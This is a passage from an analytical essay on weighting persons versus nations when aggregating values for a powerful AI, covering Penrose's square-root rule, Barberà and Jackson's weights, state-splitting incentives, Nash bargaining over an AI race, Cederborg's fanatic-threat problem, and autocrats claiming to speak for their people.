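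Penrose wanted every citizen in the world to have the same chance of deciding the outcome. A citizen decides the outcome only if her vote decides her country's position and her country's vote decides the world's.

Suppose everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. In a country with *n* voters, where *n* is odd, one voter decides the country's position only if the others split exactly in half. The probability of this is about √(2/(π*n*)), or 0.8/√*n*. It is roughly 1 in 1,250 in a country of one million voters, and 1 in 2,500 in a country of four million. Each voter in the larger country has half the chance of being decisive, so although that country has four times as many voters, it needs only twice the chance of deciding the world's position to make its citizens equal to those of the smaller one. In general, a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

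Voting power is different from voting weight. If three countries have weights of 1, 1 and 3, and a proposal needs more than half of the total, the third country has 60% of the weight and all of the power. With many countries, power and weight are usually closer. Machover notes that with 15 or more members, weights can give almost exactly the powers that Penrose wanted. Power and weight are the same if an AI blends the reports in proportion to their weights instead of following the larger side, because each country then moves the result by exactly its weight. The square root remains, because it comes from the majority vote inside each country.

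For the three imaginary countries, Penrose's rule gives weights of about 10.5, 7.7 and 5.5. X's total is 44.2%, so Y wins, as most people want. But Lepelley and colleagues show that in some federations of three unequal states, allocating seats by this rule does not minimise the probability of a referendum paradox.

The rule would give India about 384 times the weight of Tuvalu. India has almost 150,000 times as many people, so each Tuvaluan would still have about 384 times the weight of each Indian. Penrose would say that the two had equal influence. This is true if Indians make up their minds independently of one another, but most critics of the rule dispute that assumption.

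The coin-tossing model implies that India's average majority on a question would be about 31,000 people, out of nearly 1.5 billion. A lead of just two percentage points would be nearly a thousand times as large. Real people share newspapers, schools, religions and governments, so they lean the same way far more often than coins do. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) says Penrose's rule "lacks robustness". *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* points out that large jurisdictions are already underrepresented in the UN General Assembly, so if Penrose's rule gives large countries too little weight, it adds to that bias.

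### How much a delegate's vote reveals

In *On the Weights of Nations* (2006), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson replace Penrose's aim with that of maximizing the total welfare of all citizens. They assume that each country sends one delegate who votes yes or no, and conclude that a delegate's voting weight should equal the net gain the country's people can expect if the delegate's side wins.

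Assume again that everybody cares equally. If a delegate votes yes and 62% of the country's people agree while 38% disagree, the surplus in favour is 24% of the population. Nobody at the world level can see this surplus, because they see only the vote. But they can ask how large it is on average when the delegate votes yes. If *D* is the number of people who want yes minus the number who want no, the weight is

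*w* = the expected value of *D*, given that the delegate votes yes.

**Independent citizens.** If each of the *n* citizens votes by tossing a coin and the delegate follows the majority, the average size of *D* is √(2*n*/π), or about 0.8√*n*, so the weight is proportional to the square root of the population. Penrose reached the same answer, although he started from a different aim.

Barberà and Jackson give an example in which two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. The third country's citizens all agree a quarter of the time, which gives a majority margin of 3, and split two to one the rest of the time, which gives a margin of 1. The average margin is 1.5, so the countries' weights should be 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the third, as if each country had one vote. If each citizen gains 1 from a result she wants and loses 1 from a result she doesn't,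 the expected total is 1.75. Weights proportional to population would let the largest country decide everything and reduce the expected total to 1.5.

**Blocs of like-minded citizens.** Suppose that each country consists of *b* equally large blocs, such as farmers or union members. People within a bloc always agree, and each bloc takes a side independently of the others. If every country has three blocs, the average surplus is 1.5 blocs. A bloc contains *n*/3 people, so the surplus is *n*/2 people, and the weight is proportional to population. A different number of blocs changes the fraction, but the weight stays proportional to population as long as every country has the same number.

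The result depends on that last condition. If the blocs are the same size everywhere, say a million people each, a larger country has more of them, and they partly cancel one another out. Once a country has many blocs, its weight again grows with the square root of its population. So one has to know whether large countries contain more independent groups than small ones, as well as whether people in a country think alike. Barberà and Jackson suspect that large countries do contain more, though perhaps not in full proportion to their size, which would put the best weights somewhere between the two cases.

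Most questions about an AI's values have more than two possible answers. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012) applies Penrose's aim of equal influence to choices along a line, such as the level of a tax. Each delegate takes the position of their country's median voter, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. If everyone's opinion is independent, a large country's median stays very close to the centre, so its delegate is decisive more often and needs a weight proportional only to the square root of the country's population. If opinions within each country tend to shift together, this advantage disappears and the weights should be roughly proportional to population.

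If a delegate's vote is unrelated to the people's wishes, the expected value of *D* after a yes is the same as it was before the vote. If the people were equally likely to lean either way, that value is zero, and so is the delegate's weight, however many people live in the country. This result follows from Barberà and Jackson's formula, though they do not state it. They do say that a large country should get less weight than a smaller one if its delegate is a dictator whose vote is uncorrelated with the population's preferences and the smaller country's delegate is very responsive.

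Sometimes the AI's builders will know from other evidence that the people lean towards yes by, say, ten million. They should then add ten million to the yes side however the delegate votes, because they are counting the people's wishes.

Most governments fall between perfect faithfulness and none. Suppose a delegate votes with the majority with probability *q*, whatever the majority's size. The delegate's weight is then 2*q* − 1 times that of a perfectly faithful delegate. A delegate who votes with the majority 95% of the time keeps 90% of the full weight, and one who does so 60% of the time keeps 20%. If weights are proportional to population, a country of 100 million people with a 60% delegate would count as 20 million, and a country of 30 million with a 95% delegate would count as 27 million.

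The formula measures how much engineers can learn about a country's citizens from its delegate's vote, not how important those citizens are. If engineers can find out in another way what the people of the badly represented country want, they can give that evidence the weight they don't give the delegate's vote.

Barberà and Jackson's argument has two limits that matter for an AI. First, it maximises a total regardless of how that total is shared. In one of their examples, two countries have one bloc each and the third has seven. The best rule lets the third country decide everything, so votes in the two small countries have no effect. Second, the argument assumes that opinions in different countries are independent. Religion, sex, age and class all cut across borders, so a vote in Brazil is some evidence of what people in Portugal want. Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that without this assumption,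 the best rule would be much more complicated than a weighted vote.

They also separate the weights from the amount of agreement a change should require. If people lose twice as much from an unwanted change as they gain from a wanted one, a change should need two-thirds of the total weight, or three-quarters if they lose three times as much. This fits CEV's caution about steering the world but does not affect the choice between persons and states.

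The formal theory gives little support to one-state-one-weight when countries are as unequal as India and Tuvalu. Equal votes were best for countries of one, one and three citizens, but even the assumption that citizens vote as if tossing coins gives India 384 times Tuvalu's weight. The theory also applies less to an AI than to an assembly, because all these weights make up for information lost in the delegates' votes. If each country can report what share of its people hold each view, adding up the reports by population loses none of that information, so no correction is needed.

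### Splitting states

Any rule for counting gives people a reason to create more of whatever it counts. If every state has equal weight, the obvious way to gain weight is to turn one state into several. Soviet diplomats had earlier asked for a United Nations seat for each of the sixteen Soviet republics, and at Yalta in February 1945 Stalin obtained separate seats for Soviet Ukraine and Soviet Byelorussia. Moscow therefore controlled three of the original 51 votes in the General Assembly, or 5.9%. With a single seat among 49 members, it would have had 2%.

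A state that splits into *k* parts raises its combined share from 1/*S* to *k*/(*S* + *k* − 1), where *S* is the original number of states. If the United States obtained separate recognition for its fifty states, its share would rise from 0.52% to 20.7%, and every other country's would fall by a fifth. Other governments could do the same, and the weights would then depend mostly on how many parts each government was willing to split its country into.

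Square-root weights also reward splitting, though less. A country that divides into *k* equal parts multiplies its combined weight by √*k*, so fifty equal parts would have about seven times the weight of the original country. Weights proportional to population remove this advantage, because the parts' weights add up to the original country's weight.

Even so, new borders can change the result under population-scaled weights if each country's report gives only its majority's position, much as gerrymandering can change the result of an American election. Suppose that country A in the earlier example splits into two countries of 55 people. If one has 50 supporters of X and the other has 6, X's total falls from 55% to 27.5%. If each has 28 supporters of X and 27 of Y, X's total stays at 55%, but its total under one-state-one-weight rises from a third to a half.

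Barberà and Jackson point out that dividing a union into more districts does not steadily improve or worsen its decisions. A world with one district is a direct democracy, in which no information is lost. Dividing it into a few districts loses some information, but dividing it until each district has one person makes it a direct democracy again.

Existing states can resist splitting by refusing to recognise new states, but that gives them power over whose values count. A new member of the United Nations needs the support of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it. Kosovo has its own government and many countries recognise it, but like Taiwan it has no UN seat. If only UN members counted, Kosovo's people would either have no weight or add to the weight of Serbia, which claims the territory.

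### Multiplying people

A count based on population gives governments a reason to increase their populations or overstate them. Nigeria annulled its censuses of 1962 and 1973 amid accusations that regions had inflated their figures to gain seats and money. A government could also give passports to people abroad or pay families to have more children.

Adding residents gives a government more influence under population-scaled national weights than under one-person-one-weight. If the government reports its country's values, each new resident adds to its weight, whatever that resident thinks. If people are counted directly, the government gains only when the new residents agree with it, and children often disagree with the government that paid for them.

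Copied digital minds would remove that protection. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2021) considers minds that run on computers and could reproduce as fast as people built the hardware. A copy starts with the original's values, so whoever chooses which mind to copy also chooses the new voters. Given enough computers, one mind that doubled every hour would outnumber the present human population after 33 hours.

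Counting only living humans, as CEV does, avoids most of this problem but leaves open whether a digital copy of a person counts as a living human. The builders could remove the reward for copying by giving all copies of a person one share to divide among themselves. This rule becomes harder to defend once the copies have lived apart for years and want different things, since each would have as good a claim to be a separate person as an identical twin has.

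### Fixing weights at a date

A simpler remedy is to count once and keep the result. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on international AI projects, favours fixed votes for countries for this reason. The builders should choose a date for the count that has already passed when they announce it, because a future date would set off a rush to issue passports or copy minds before then.

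Fixed weights grow less fair as populations change. Suppose two countries each have 50 million people on the chosen date. If one grows by 2% a year and the other shrinks by 0.5% a year, they will have about 135 million and 39 million people after fifty years. Their weights will still be equal, so each person in the shrinking country will have about three and a half times the weight of a person in the growing one. England kept some parliamentary boroughs for centuries after most of their people had left. Old Sarum had almost no residents but sent two members to Parliament until 1832, while Manchester had no members of its own.

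A fixed list of states has the same problem. A list from 1945 would contain only four African countries, because European empires still ruled most of the continent. The builders could let new states divide the weight of the state they came from, so that governments couldn't gain weight by splitting. But former colonies would then get a share of the weight their old rulers held in 1945.

If the list of persons is fixed, each person's share ends when they die unless someone inherits it, whereas national weights pass to whoever lives in the country later. After about 120 years, nobody on the list would be alive. People born later would depend on how much the listed people had cared about them, as animals and the dead do in Yudkowsky's scheme. This may be acceptable if the AI uses the list once to work out its values and those values include concern for future people, but it is much harder to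 accept if the list permanently determines who may change the AI's values.

Recounting every ten or twenty years would keep the weights closer to the population, but it would bring back some of the reward for adding people. Limiting how much any country's share could rise between counts would reduce that reward, but it would also delay fair treatment for countries that had grown for ordinary reasons.

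### People whom national counts miss

National totals also depend on whether a country counts its residents or its citizens. Population statistics normally count residents. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine residents in ten are foreigners, so each country would have several times more weight if residents were counted instead of citizens. If the governments decided how to use that weight, most of it would come from Indian, Bangladeshi and other migrant workers.

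Counting citizens would return those workers' shares to their home countries, but it would also return refugees' shares to theirs. A Syrian who fled to Germany from Bashar al-Assad's government would have added to that government's weight. Counting residents would give her share to Germany, where she might have no vote for years. People with two nationalities could count twice if citizens were counted, and millions of stateless people would not count at all. Many Rohingya are stateless because Myanmar does not recognise them as citizens. Counting residents would include those still in Myanmar, but it would give their weight to the authorities that deny them citizenship.

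Reports that preserve proportions would solve part of the problem if the people preparing them asked foreigners and refugees as well as citizens. An emigrant may care about the future of two countries, and under one-person-one-weight she can divide her single share between them as she likes. But the builders still have to find her, and if they rely on passports, electoral rolls or birth registers, they will miss many of the same people the national counts miss.

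## What bargaining theory says a powerful state would accept

A government that leads in AI can compare the share a counting rule would give it with what it could expect from going ahead alone. If going ahead alone looks better, it will probably refuse the rule, however fair the rule is. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, makes this comparison precise, but it requires numbers nobody has, so the races and winning chances below are illustrative.

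### The disagreement point

Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, define a bargaining problem by the outcomes that two parties could reach together and a *disagreement point*, which is what each of them gets if they reach no agreement. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. He derived this from four conditions:

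- The parties do not settle for an outcome if another would make both of them better off.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- The units in which each party measures its satisfaction make no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Dropping the second condition allows some parties to count for more than others. The *weighted Nash solution* maximises

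(*x*₁ − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*x*₂ − *d*₂)^*w*₂ × …

where *x* is what a party gets, *d* is its disagreement payoff, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose the parties are dividing a single prize of size 1, and each values its share in proportion to the share's size. Party *s* then gets

*x*ₛ = *d*ₛ + *w*ₛ × (1 − the sum of all *d*)

Each party keeps what it would have had anyway, and the weights divide only what the agreement adds.

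Game theorists have tried to explain where the weights come from. Anbarci and Sun describe models in which two parties take turns making offers and the more patient one ends up with more weight. If a month's delay reduces the prize's value by 1% for one side and 3% for the other, the first side gets about three-quarters of the gain. In other models, a party's weight is its chance of making the next proposal. Neither explanation involves population, so if powerful states agreed to divide the gain by population, they would be making a moral concession that their bargaining position didn't require.

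### Equal shares of everything, or of the gain

Let 1 stand for full control of a powerful AI's value target. Suppose a race to build the AI would leave the United States with 0.30, China with 0.15 and the rest of the world with 0.05, and would destroy the remaining 0.50, perhaps because it has an even chance of ending in catastrophe. An agreement that avoids the race would then save that 0.50.

"Including everyone equally" could mean dividing the whole prize equally, or letting each party keep its disagreement payoff and dividing only the remaining 0.50 equally. The table shows both, using the population shares given earlier.

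| Outcome | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, with 0.50 destroyed | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Everything divided by population | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Everything divided among 193 equal states | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| Gain divided by population | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Gain divided among 193 equal states | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

If the parties divided everything, the United States would lose most of what it expects from the race, whether they counted people or states. China would do slightly better than in the race if they counted people and far worse if they counted states. If the parties divided only the gain over what they expect from the race, none of them would be worse off.

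Once the parties have agreed to divide only the gain, the United States hardly cares whether they count people or states, since it gets 0.32 if they count people and 0.30 if they count states. The choice matters more to China and India. India's share of the gain would be about 0.09 if the parties counted people and 0.003 if they counted states. In this example, the strongest party cares much more about keeping its disagreement payoff than about which of the two is counted.

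Dividing the gain equally also falls far short of counting everyone equally. When the gain is divided by population, the average American ends up with about 7.6 times an equal share of the whole, the average Chinese person with 1.4 times, and the average person elsewhere with 0.56 times.

A more dangerous race would narrow these differences. If it destroyed 0.95 of everything and left the rest in the same proportions, the United States could expect only 0.03 from racing, so it would do better to accept its population's share of 0.042. The case for equal inclusion as a bargain therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments think a race would be, including for the winner.

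### Gambling on an outright win

A state that already controls 4% of an enormously rich future may not care much about getting another 4%. To allow for this, suppose a state values a share *s* at *s* raised to the power *a*. Doubling the share then doubles its value if *a* is 1, but adds 41% if *a* is 0.5 and only 7% if *a* is 0.1.

Suppose the state can choose between a guaranteed equal share and a race that gives it everything with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The race is worth *p* to the state, so it prefers the equal share whenever *p* is less than that share raised to the power *a*.

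| The state prefers an equal share if its chance of winning is below | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by population | 4.2% | 20.5% | 73% |
| China, by population | 17% | 41% | 84% |
| Any single state, one-state-one-weight | 0.5% | 7% | 59% |

If the United States had a 30% chance of winning outright, it would accept its population's share if *a* were below about 0.38, but one share in 193 only if *a* were below about 0.23. China, with a 15% chance, would accept its population's share at all three values of *a* in the table, but one share in 193 only if *a* were below about 0.36. So both countries would more readily accept equal weight for persons than equal weight for states.

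A low *a* makes sense for a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and prosperous, because a small part of a very rich world could pay for that. It makes less sense for a government with ambitions for the whole world, and one that wants its religion or political system to prevail everywhere may have an *a* close to 1. The unsigned comment on Arbital made a similar point about individuals.

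The results also depend on the assumption that losing is as bad as getting nothing. Suppose the winner left the loser with 1% of everything. With *a* at 0.1, the United States would value that 1% at 63% of the whole prize, and it would accept its population's share only if its chance of winning were below 26%, instead of 73%. It would never accept one share in 193, because it would get more even by losing. Being easily satisfied makes a state more willing to accept an equal share, but it also makes losing less bad when the winner leaves the loser something.

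### What these calculations leave out

The calculations assume that states agree about their chances of winning. If the United States thought it had a 60% chance and China thought it had 55%, and each valued shares in proportion to their size, no division could satisfy both. Even if their true chances added up to only 45%, so that both could gain a lot from agreeing, neither government would realize it.

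The formulas also assume that states keep their promises. A government that pauses its AI project as part of an agreement may be weaker a year later, and the others could then demand a new division. It would want inspections, or some control over the AI itself, before it gave up its lead. The formulas further assume that influence over a value target can be divided like money. An AI might spend resources on many projects, but it either permits or forbids people to create and own artificial minds. A party that loses on such a question would need compensation elsewhere, and it might not accept any.

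States may also care about relative position. The model does not fit a state that would rather have 10% while its rival has 5% than 20% while its rival has 40%.

This account also omits the possibility that some parties may make a separate deal. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) study bargaining in which groups, as well as individuals, have outside options. Their solution still maximises the product of gains over individual disagreement payoffs, but what a group could get by itself constrains the result.

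Suppose that the United States and China could avoid the race by themselves and secure 0.80 between them. In a simple version of this approach, any wider agreement must give the two of them at least 0.80 together. Dividing the gain by population would have given them only 0.56, so the rest of the world's share falls from 0.44 to 0.20. That is still four times what it would get from the race, but only a quarter of its share of the world's population. The main threat to equal inclusion may be two leading powers that cooperate with each other and see no need to include anybody else.

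### A ruler who values only what he controls

So far the state has valued whatever its people get. A ruler might instead value only what his own government controls. If his country had China's population and a 15% chance of winning the race, one-person-one-weight would give his people 17% of the total but give him only one share in 8.3 billion. Even if *a* were 0.1, he would accept this only if his chance of winning were below about 10%. If *a* were 0.5, the threshold would be about 0.001%.

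Population-scaled national weights would suit him much better if his government supplied the country's values. He would then control the whole 17%, more than the 15% he expects from the race, so he would accept them even if *a* were 1. One-state-one-weight would give him control of only 0.5%. For him, population-scaled national weights differ from one-person-one-weight only in who supplies the country's values.

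Dividing only the gain by persons would not persuade the ruler either. His government would keep its 0.15 and his people would receive 0.085, but his own position would hardly improve. The other parties would have to offer his government something extra, and citizens elsewhere might reasonably object to rewarding a ruler for letting his own people count.

### Who counts as a player

Nash's second condition requires equal treatment for parties in identical positions, but someone still has to decide who the parties are. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that unequal weights can come from equal treatment of unequal numbers of players. Suppose one side consists of three identical players who all get the same result, and the other side is a single player. The unweighted formula multiplies every player's gain together, so the first side's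 gain appears three times. This is the same as giving the first side a weight of three-quarters and the second one-quarter. Kalai proved that copying players in this way produces exactly the family of weighted solutions.

Treating every person as a player therefore produces population weights, and treating every state as a player produces equal national weights. If the United States, China and the rest of the world bargained as three equal players in the earlier example, their shares would be about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. If the other 191 states bargained separately, their combined share would be 0.54, so they would lose more than half of it by forming a single bloc.

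This is an example of the *joint-bargaining paradox*, which the economist John Harsanyi described in 1977, in which a person can do worse by bargaining as a member of a group than alone. Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a coalition as one institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition is not advantageous in pure bargaining, where no one gains unless everyone agrees, but that it can be in other situations. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, repeat Chae and Heidhues's explanation that a group that bargains as one reduces its several "rights to talk" to one, which helps outsiders.

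*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) gives an example with three players. The first two can get 1 each without the third, whether or not they join forces, and the third can get about 2.69 alone. All three together can get about 5.19, which is 0.5 more than the two sides get separately. If everyone bargains individually, the first two can expect about 1.135 each. If those two bargain as one, their side gets half of the extra 0.5, so each gets only 1.125 and is paradoxically worse off for joining forces. But if their side makes the proposal two times out of three, in line with its size, it gets two-thirds of the extra 0.5 and each gets about 1.167. The 2012 version of the paper shows that weighting groups by size removes the paradox in every game where a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

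Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a fixed exponent. An exponent of 0 gives all states equal power, an exponent of 1 gives them power in proportion to population, and an exponent of one-half resembles Penrose's square-root rule. Their conditions do not determine which exponent is right, so the parties would still have to choose between persons and states on other grounds.

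A larger population may give a state no advantage in actual negotiations. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that divide a fixed sum and must each win their members' approval for the result. A group's total does not depend on its size, but it rises with the majority needed for approval, because a group that is harder to satisfy has to be offered more. A state that needs two-thirds of its legislature to approve a treaty might therefore gain, while a billion citizens who cannot approve or reject the treaty would add nothing to their state's share.

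Groups may also have reasons to concentrate authority. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* models a group whose members disagree about what to offer an outsider and do not know how determined the outsider is. The group starts with a democratic procedure, but the members who have influence over its proposals give up that influence one after another, until one member does all the negotiating. A democratic country could go through the same process, so that a single office supplies its values when it enters an AI agreement.

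### The random-dictator baseline

In Bostrom's parliamentary model, the baseline gives each delegate a chance of becoming dictator. This is another kind of disagreement point, and it is closely related to Nash's solution. Anbarci and Sun study *midpoint domination*, which requires that each of two parties do at least as well as it could expect if a coin toss chose the dictator. They generalise this condition to unequal chances and show that only the weighted Nash solution meets both it and Nash's fourth condition. The weights are the parties' chances of becoming dictator.

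In their version, however, a dictator can take everything above the other party's disagreement payoff, but cannot make that party worse off than it would have been without an agreement. A dictator who controlled a superintelligence could leave the other party much worse off than that.

This is the source of the problem that Thomas Cederborg identified in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) and that Yudkowsky accepted. The delegates must negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, although it never will. A few fanatics can then trade a small chance of inflicting the maximum punishment on everyone else for a large chance of inflicting a lesser one. Simply removing the imaginary lottery would let any solid majority, however narrow, do whatever it liked to everyone else.

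The size of the threat depends on the hostile party's chance of winning the lottery, *h*. Suppose that everyone else values a good future at 1, an empty one at 0, and the hostile party's hell at −*k*, and that any other dictator would create the good future. The lottery is then worth (1 − *h*) − *hk* to everyone else. If *k* is greater than (1 − *h*)/*h*, this value is negative, and they would accept an empty future to avoid the lottery.

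| Hostile party | Chance of becoming dictator | How many times as bad as a good future is good hell must be |
|---|---|---|
| One person, when persons count equally | 1 in 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
| 1% of humanity, when persons count equally | 1% | 99 |
| One ruler, when states count equally | 0.52% | 192 |
| Ruler of a country with the United States' population, with population-scaled national weights | 4.2% | 23 |
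| Ruler of a country with China's population, with population-scaled national weights | 17% | 5 |

The last three rows assume that the ruler supplies his country's values. If states count equally, his chance is about 43 million times that of any individual when persons count equally. A hostile movement would need 43 million sincere members to pose the same threat, and about 1.4 billion to match a ruler who supplies the values of a country as large as China.

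Using nations as the units would also make bluffing easier. In CEV, an AI that models each person's mind could tell a sincere wish to harm others from a negotiating tactic. If the AI instead took a government's report at face value, a ruler could falsely claim to want a hell and get the same concessions as a ruler who did want one.

Counting persons reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Cederborg sets no limit on how bad the maximum punishment could be, and if hell could be more than 8.3 billion times as bad as a good future is good, one sincere fanatic would be enough to create it. To prevent fanatics from threatening a person in this way, Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any wish about that person unless the wish expresses concern for their well-being or they approve of the AI taking it into account.

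The same remedy would do less if it protected states. Each government could block other governments' hostile wishes about its country, so a ruler could no longer threaten his neighbours. But if he wanted to punish dissidents at home, that wish would concern only his own country, and he could approve it on the country's behalf.

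## When an authoritarian government claims to speak for its people

Most people live under governments they could not easily vote out. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's annual survey, classifies 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies at the end of 2025. It divides autocracies into closed ones, which don't let people choose their leaders in multiparty elections, and electoral ones, which hold such elections but not freely or fairly. It divides democracies into electoral ones, which hold reasonably free and fair elections, and liberal ones, which also have courts and parliaments that can restrain the government.

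| Type of government | Countries | Share of countries | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 17% | 7% |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 31% | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 32% | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 20% | 28% |

Autocracies would have about 51% of the total weight if countries counted equally and 74% if they were weighted by population. V-Dem classifies four of the five most populous countries (India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan) as autocracies. It leaves out microstates such as Tuvalu and includes some territories, such as Hong Kong, so autocracies' share of United Nations members would be slightly different.

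Nord and colleagues also have to choose between persons and states when they measure how democratic the world is. Democracy has fallen back to its 1995 level for the average country and to its 1978 level for the average person. They emphasize the figure for the average person because democracy is rule by the people, and they don't think that progress in the Seychelles makes up for decline in India. However, the 74% is the share of people who live under autocratic rulers, not a measure of what those people want. It gives the rulers power over an AI's values only if they are the ones who say what their people value.

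### Three rules and three kinds of voice

Each of the three rules for weight can go with any of three kinds of voice.

| | The government states its people's values | A sample of the people answers | The AI models each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-person-one-weight** | Rulers of populous countries gain, because they answer for every citizen. Their opponents count in favour of views they reject. | Nobody gains from living in a particular country. People whom the sample misses, or who are afraid to answer honestly, lose their voice. | Nobody gains from living in a particular country. The AI may misjudge people who have left few records or false ones. |
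| **One-state-one-weight** | Rulers of small countries gain most. Their opponents have no voice. | People in small countries gain. People in large countries have a voice but very little weight. | People in small countries gain. The AI can find minorities that a sample would miss, but those in large countries still have very little weight. |
| **Population-scaled national weights** | Rulers of populous countries gain most, and each opponent adds to a ruler's weight. | The result matches one-person-one-weight, apart from sampling error, if each country's block divides as its sample does. | The result matches one-person-one-weight if the AI keeps each person's answer separate. If it enters only each country's majority view, national minorities lose their voice. |

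When governments supply the values, weighting each person equally gives the same result as weighting each country by its population. A government that fills in 100 million individual answers has as much influence as one that casts a single vote weighted by 100 million. So a promise to count every person equally means little until the designers say where the answers will come from.

A hypothetical country has 100 million people, about 1.2% of humanity, and its government wants an AI to permit some practice. Thirty million citizens agree and 70 million disagree. If the AI's designers count the citizens directly, the country adds 0.36% to the total for permission and 0.84% to the total against. If they let the government speak for everyone, the country adds 1.2% for permission and nothing against. On this question, the 70 million would do better if the designers left out their country altogether,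 because they would not be counted as supporting permission.

One-state-one-weight would give this government 0.52%, however many people it ruled. For people in large autocracies, the worst arrangement in the grid is therefore one in which the government speaks for them and its weight follows population. In autocracies with fewer than about 43 million people, one-state-one-weight would give the ruler more than weighting by population would. But only under population weighting does a ruler gain weight for each additional person he silences. The Taliban bar girls in Afghanistan from secondary school, and about half of the weight they gained from population would come from women and girls.

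This arrangement would also give autocratic governments 74% of the world's total, enough to pass a two-thirds threshold without any democracy's support. They would not vote as a bloc, since India and China, for example, have fought over their border, but they might well agree that an AI should not help citizens organise against governments.

### The three-fifths clause

The United States Constitution of 1787 gave slaveholding states more seats in the House of Representatives by counting slaves, who could not vote. It divided seats among the states according to their free population plus three-fifths of "all other Persons", which meant slaves. Southern delegates had wanted to count slaves fully, and many northern delegates had not wanted to count them at all.

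The census of 1790 found 454,983 free people and 292,627 slaves in Virginia, and 430,636 free people and 3,737 slaves in Pennsylvania. Congress then gave each state one seat for every 33,000 people in its adjusted count, ignoring remainders. Virginia's adjusted count was

454,983 + (3/5 × 292,627) = 630,559

which gave it 19 seats. The table compares this with the two alternatives.

| How much each slave counts | Virginia's seats | Pennsylvania's seats |
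|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 13 |
| Three-fifths (the actual rule) | 19 | 13 |
| One | 22 | 13 |

Counting slaves as whole persons would have been worse for them than counting them as three-fifths of a person, though people often describe the three-fifths clause as an insult to them. A full count would have given Virginia's voters three more House seats with which to defend slavery. Not counting slaves at all would have been best for them, short of letting them vote. The clause also increased a slaveholding state's share of direct federal taxes, but Congress seldom levied any.

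The problem continued after slavery ended. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 ended the three-fifths rule, so Black Southerners counted fully toward their states' seats in the House. When Southern states later stopped most of them from voting, those states kept the additional seats. The amendment's remedy was to reduce a state's representation in proportion to the number of adult men it kept from voting, but Congress never applied it.

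Citizens of a modern autocracy are not slaves, and many of them agree with their government, some enthusiastically. A ruler's statement may therefore partly reflect their views, whereas a slaveholder's vote on slavery did not reflect enslaved people's views. Even so, the ruler gains weight from people who disagree with him, as Virginia did from the people it enslaved.

### How international law decides who speaks

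International law has usually followed the doctrine of *effective control*, under which whoever controls a country's territory and people is its government, however they came to power. The legal scholar Brad Roth (2011), in *Secessions, Coups and the International Rule of Law*, finds this unappealing and compares it to trial by ordeal, since outsiders stay out of a civil conflict and respect the result. But the doctrine has a serious purpose, which is to stop foreign powers from choosing other countries' governments.

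Article 21(3) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, states that "the will of the people shall be the basis of the authority of government" and that people must express this will in regular and genuine elections, with equal suffrage and a secret vote. But the Declaration is not a treaty, and Roth (2015), in *Whither Democratic Legitimism*, agrees with another legal scholar, Erika de Wet, that customary international law does not yet make democratic legitimacy a condition for recognising a government. A ruler who never holds a genuine election can still sign treaties on behalf of his people, presumably including a treaty about AI.

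The United Nations has to decide who speaks for a country whenever two governments claim its seat. *Representation of Member States at the United Nations* (Amirfar, Zamour and Pickard, 2022) describes the process. A Credentials Committee of nine countries, always including China, Russia and the United States, meets behind closed doors and makes a recommendation that the General Assembly usually accepts without debate. In 1950 the UN's lawyers suggested asking whether a new government had effective authority over its territory and whether most of the population habitually obeyed it. The Assembly instead chose a vaguer standard, based on the principles of the UN Charter and the circumstances of each case.

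In 1974 this flexibility allowed the Assembly to reject the delegates of South Africa's apartheid government, even though that government controlled its territory. More often, the committee seems to favour whoever held the seat before. It almost never gives reasons, but Amirfar and colleagues infer that it also considers democracy and human rights. Their law firm has advised a member of Myanmar's ousted government, so they are not entirely neutral on this point.

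Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021, and elected politicians then formed a rival National Unity Government. In September 2026 the army-backed regime announced that it had revoked the status of Kyaw Moe Tun, the UN ambassador loyal to that rival government, and it wants a former colonel to replace him. He kept the seat on 2 December because the UN's credentials committee deferred its decision, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). A statement by 191 civil society groups in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026) calls him the "true voice" of Myanmar's peoples and presents the outcome as a clear rejection of the army, which is a stronger claim than a deferral supports. Amirfar and colleagues point out that the International Court of Justice heard a minister from the military government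 in 2022 while the General Assembly was still seating that government's opponents, so two rival governments represented one country in two parts of the UN.

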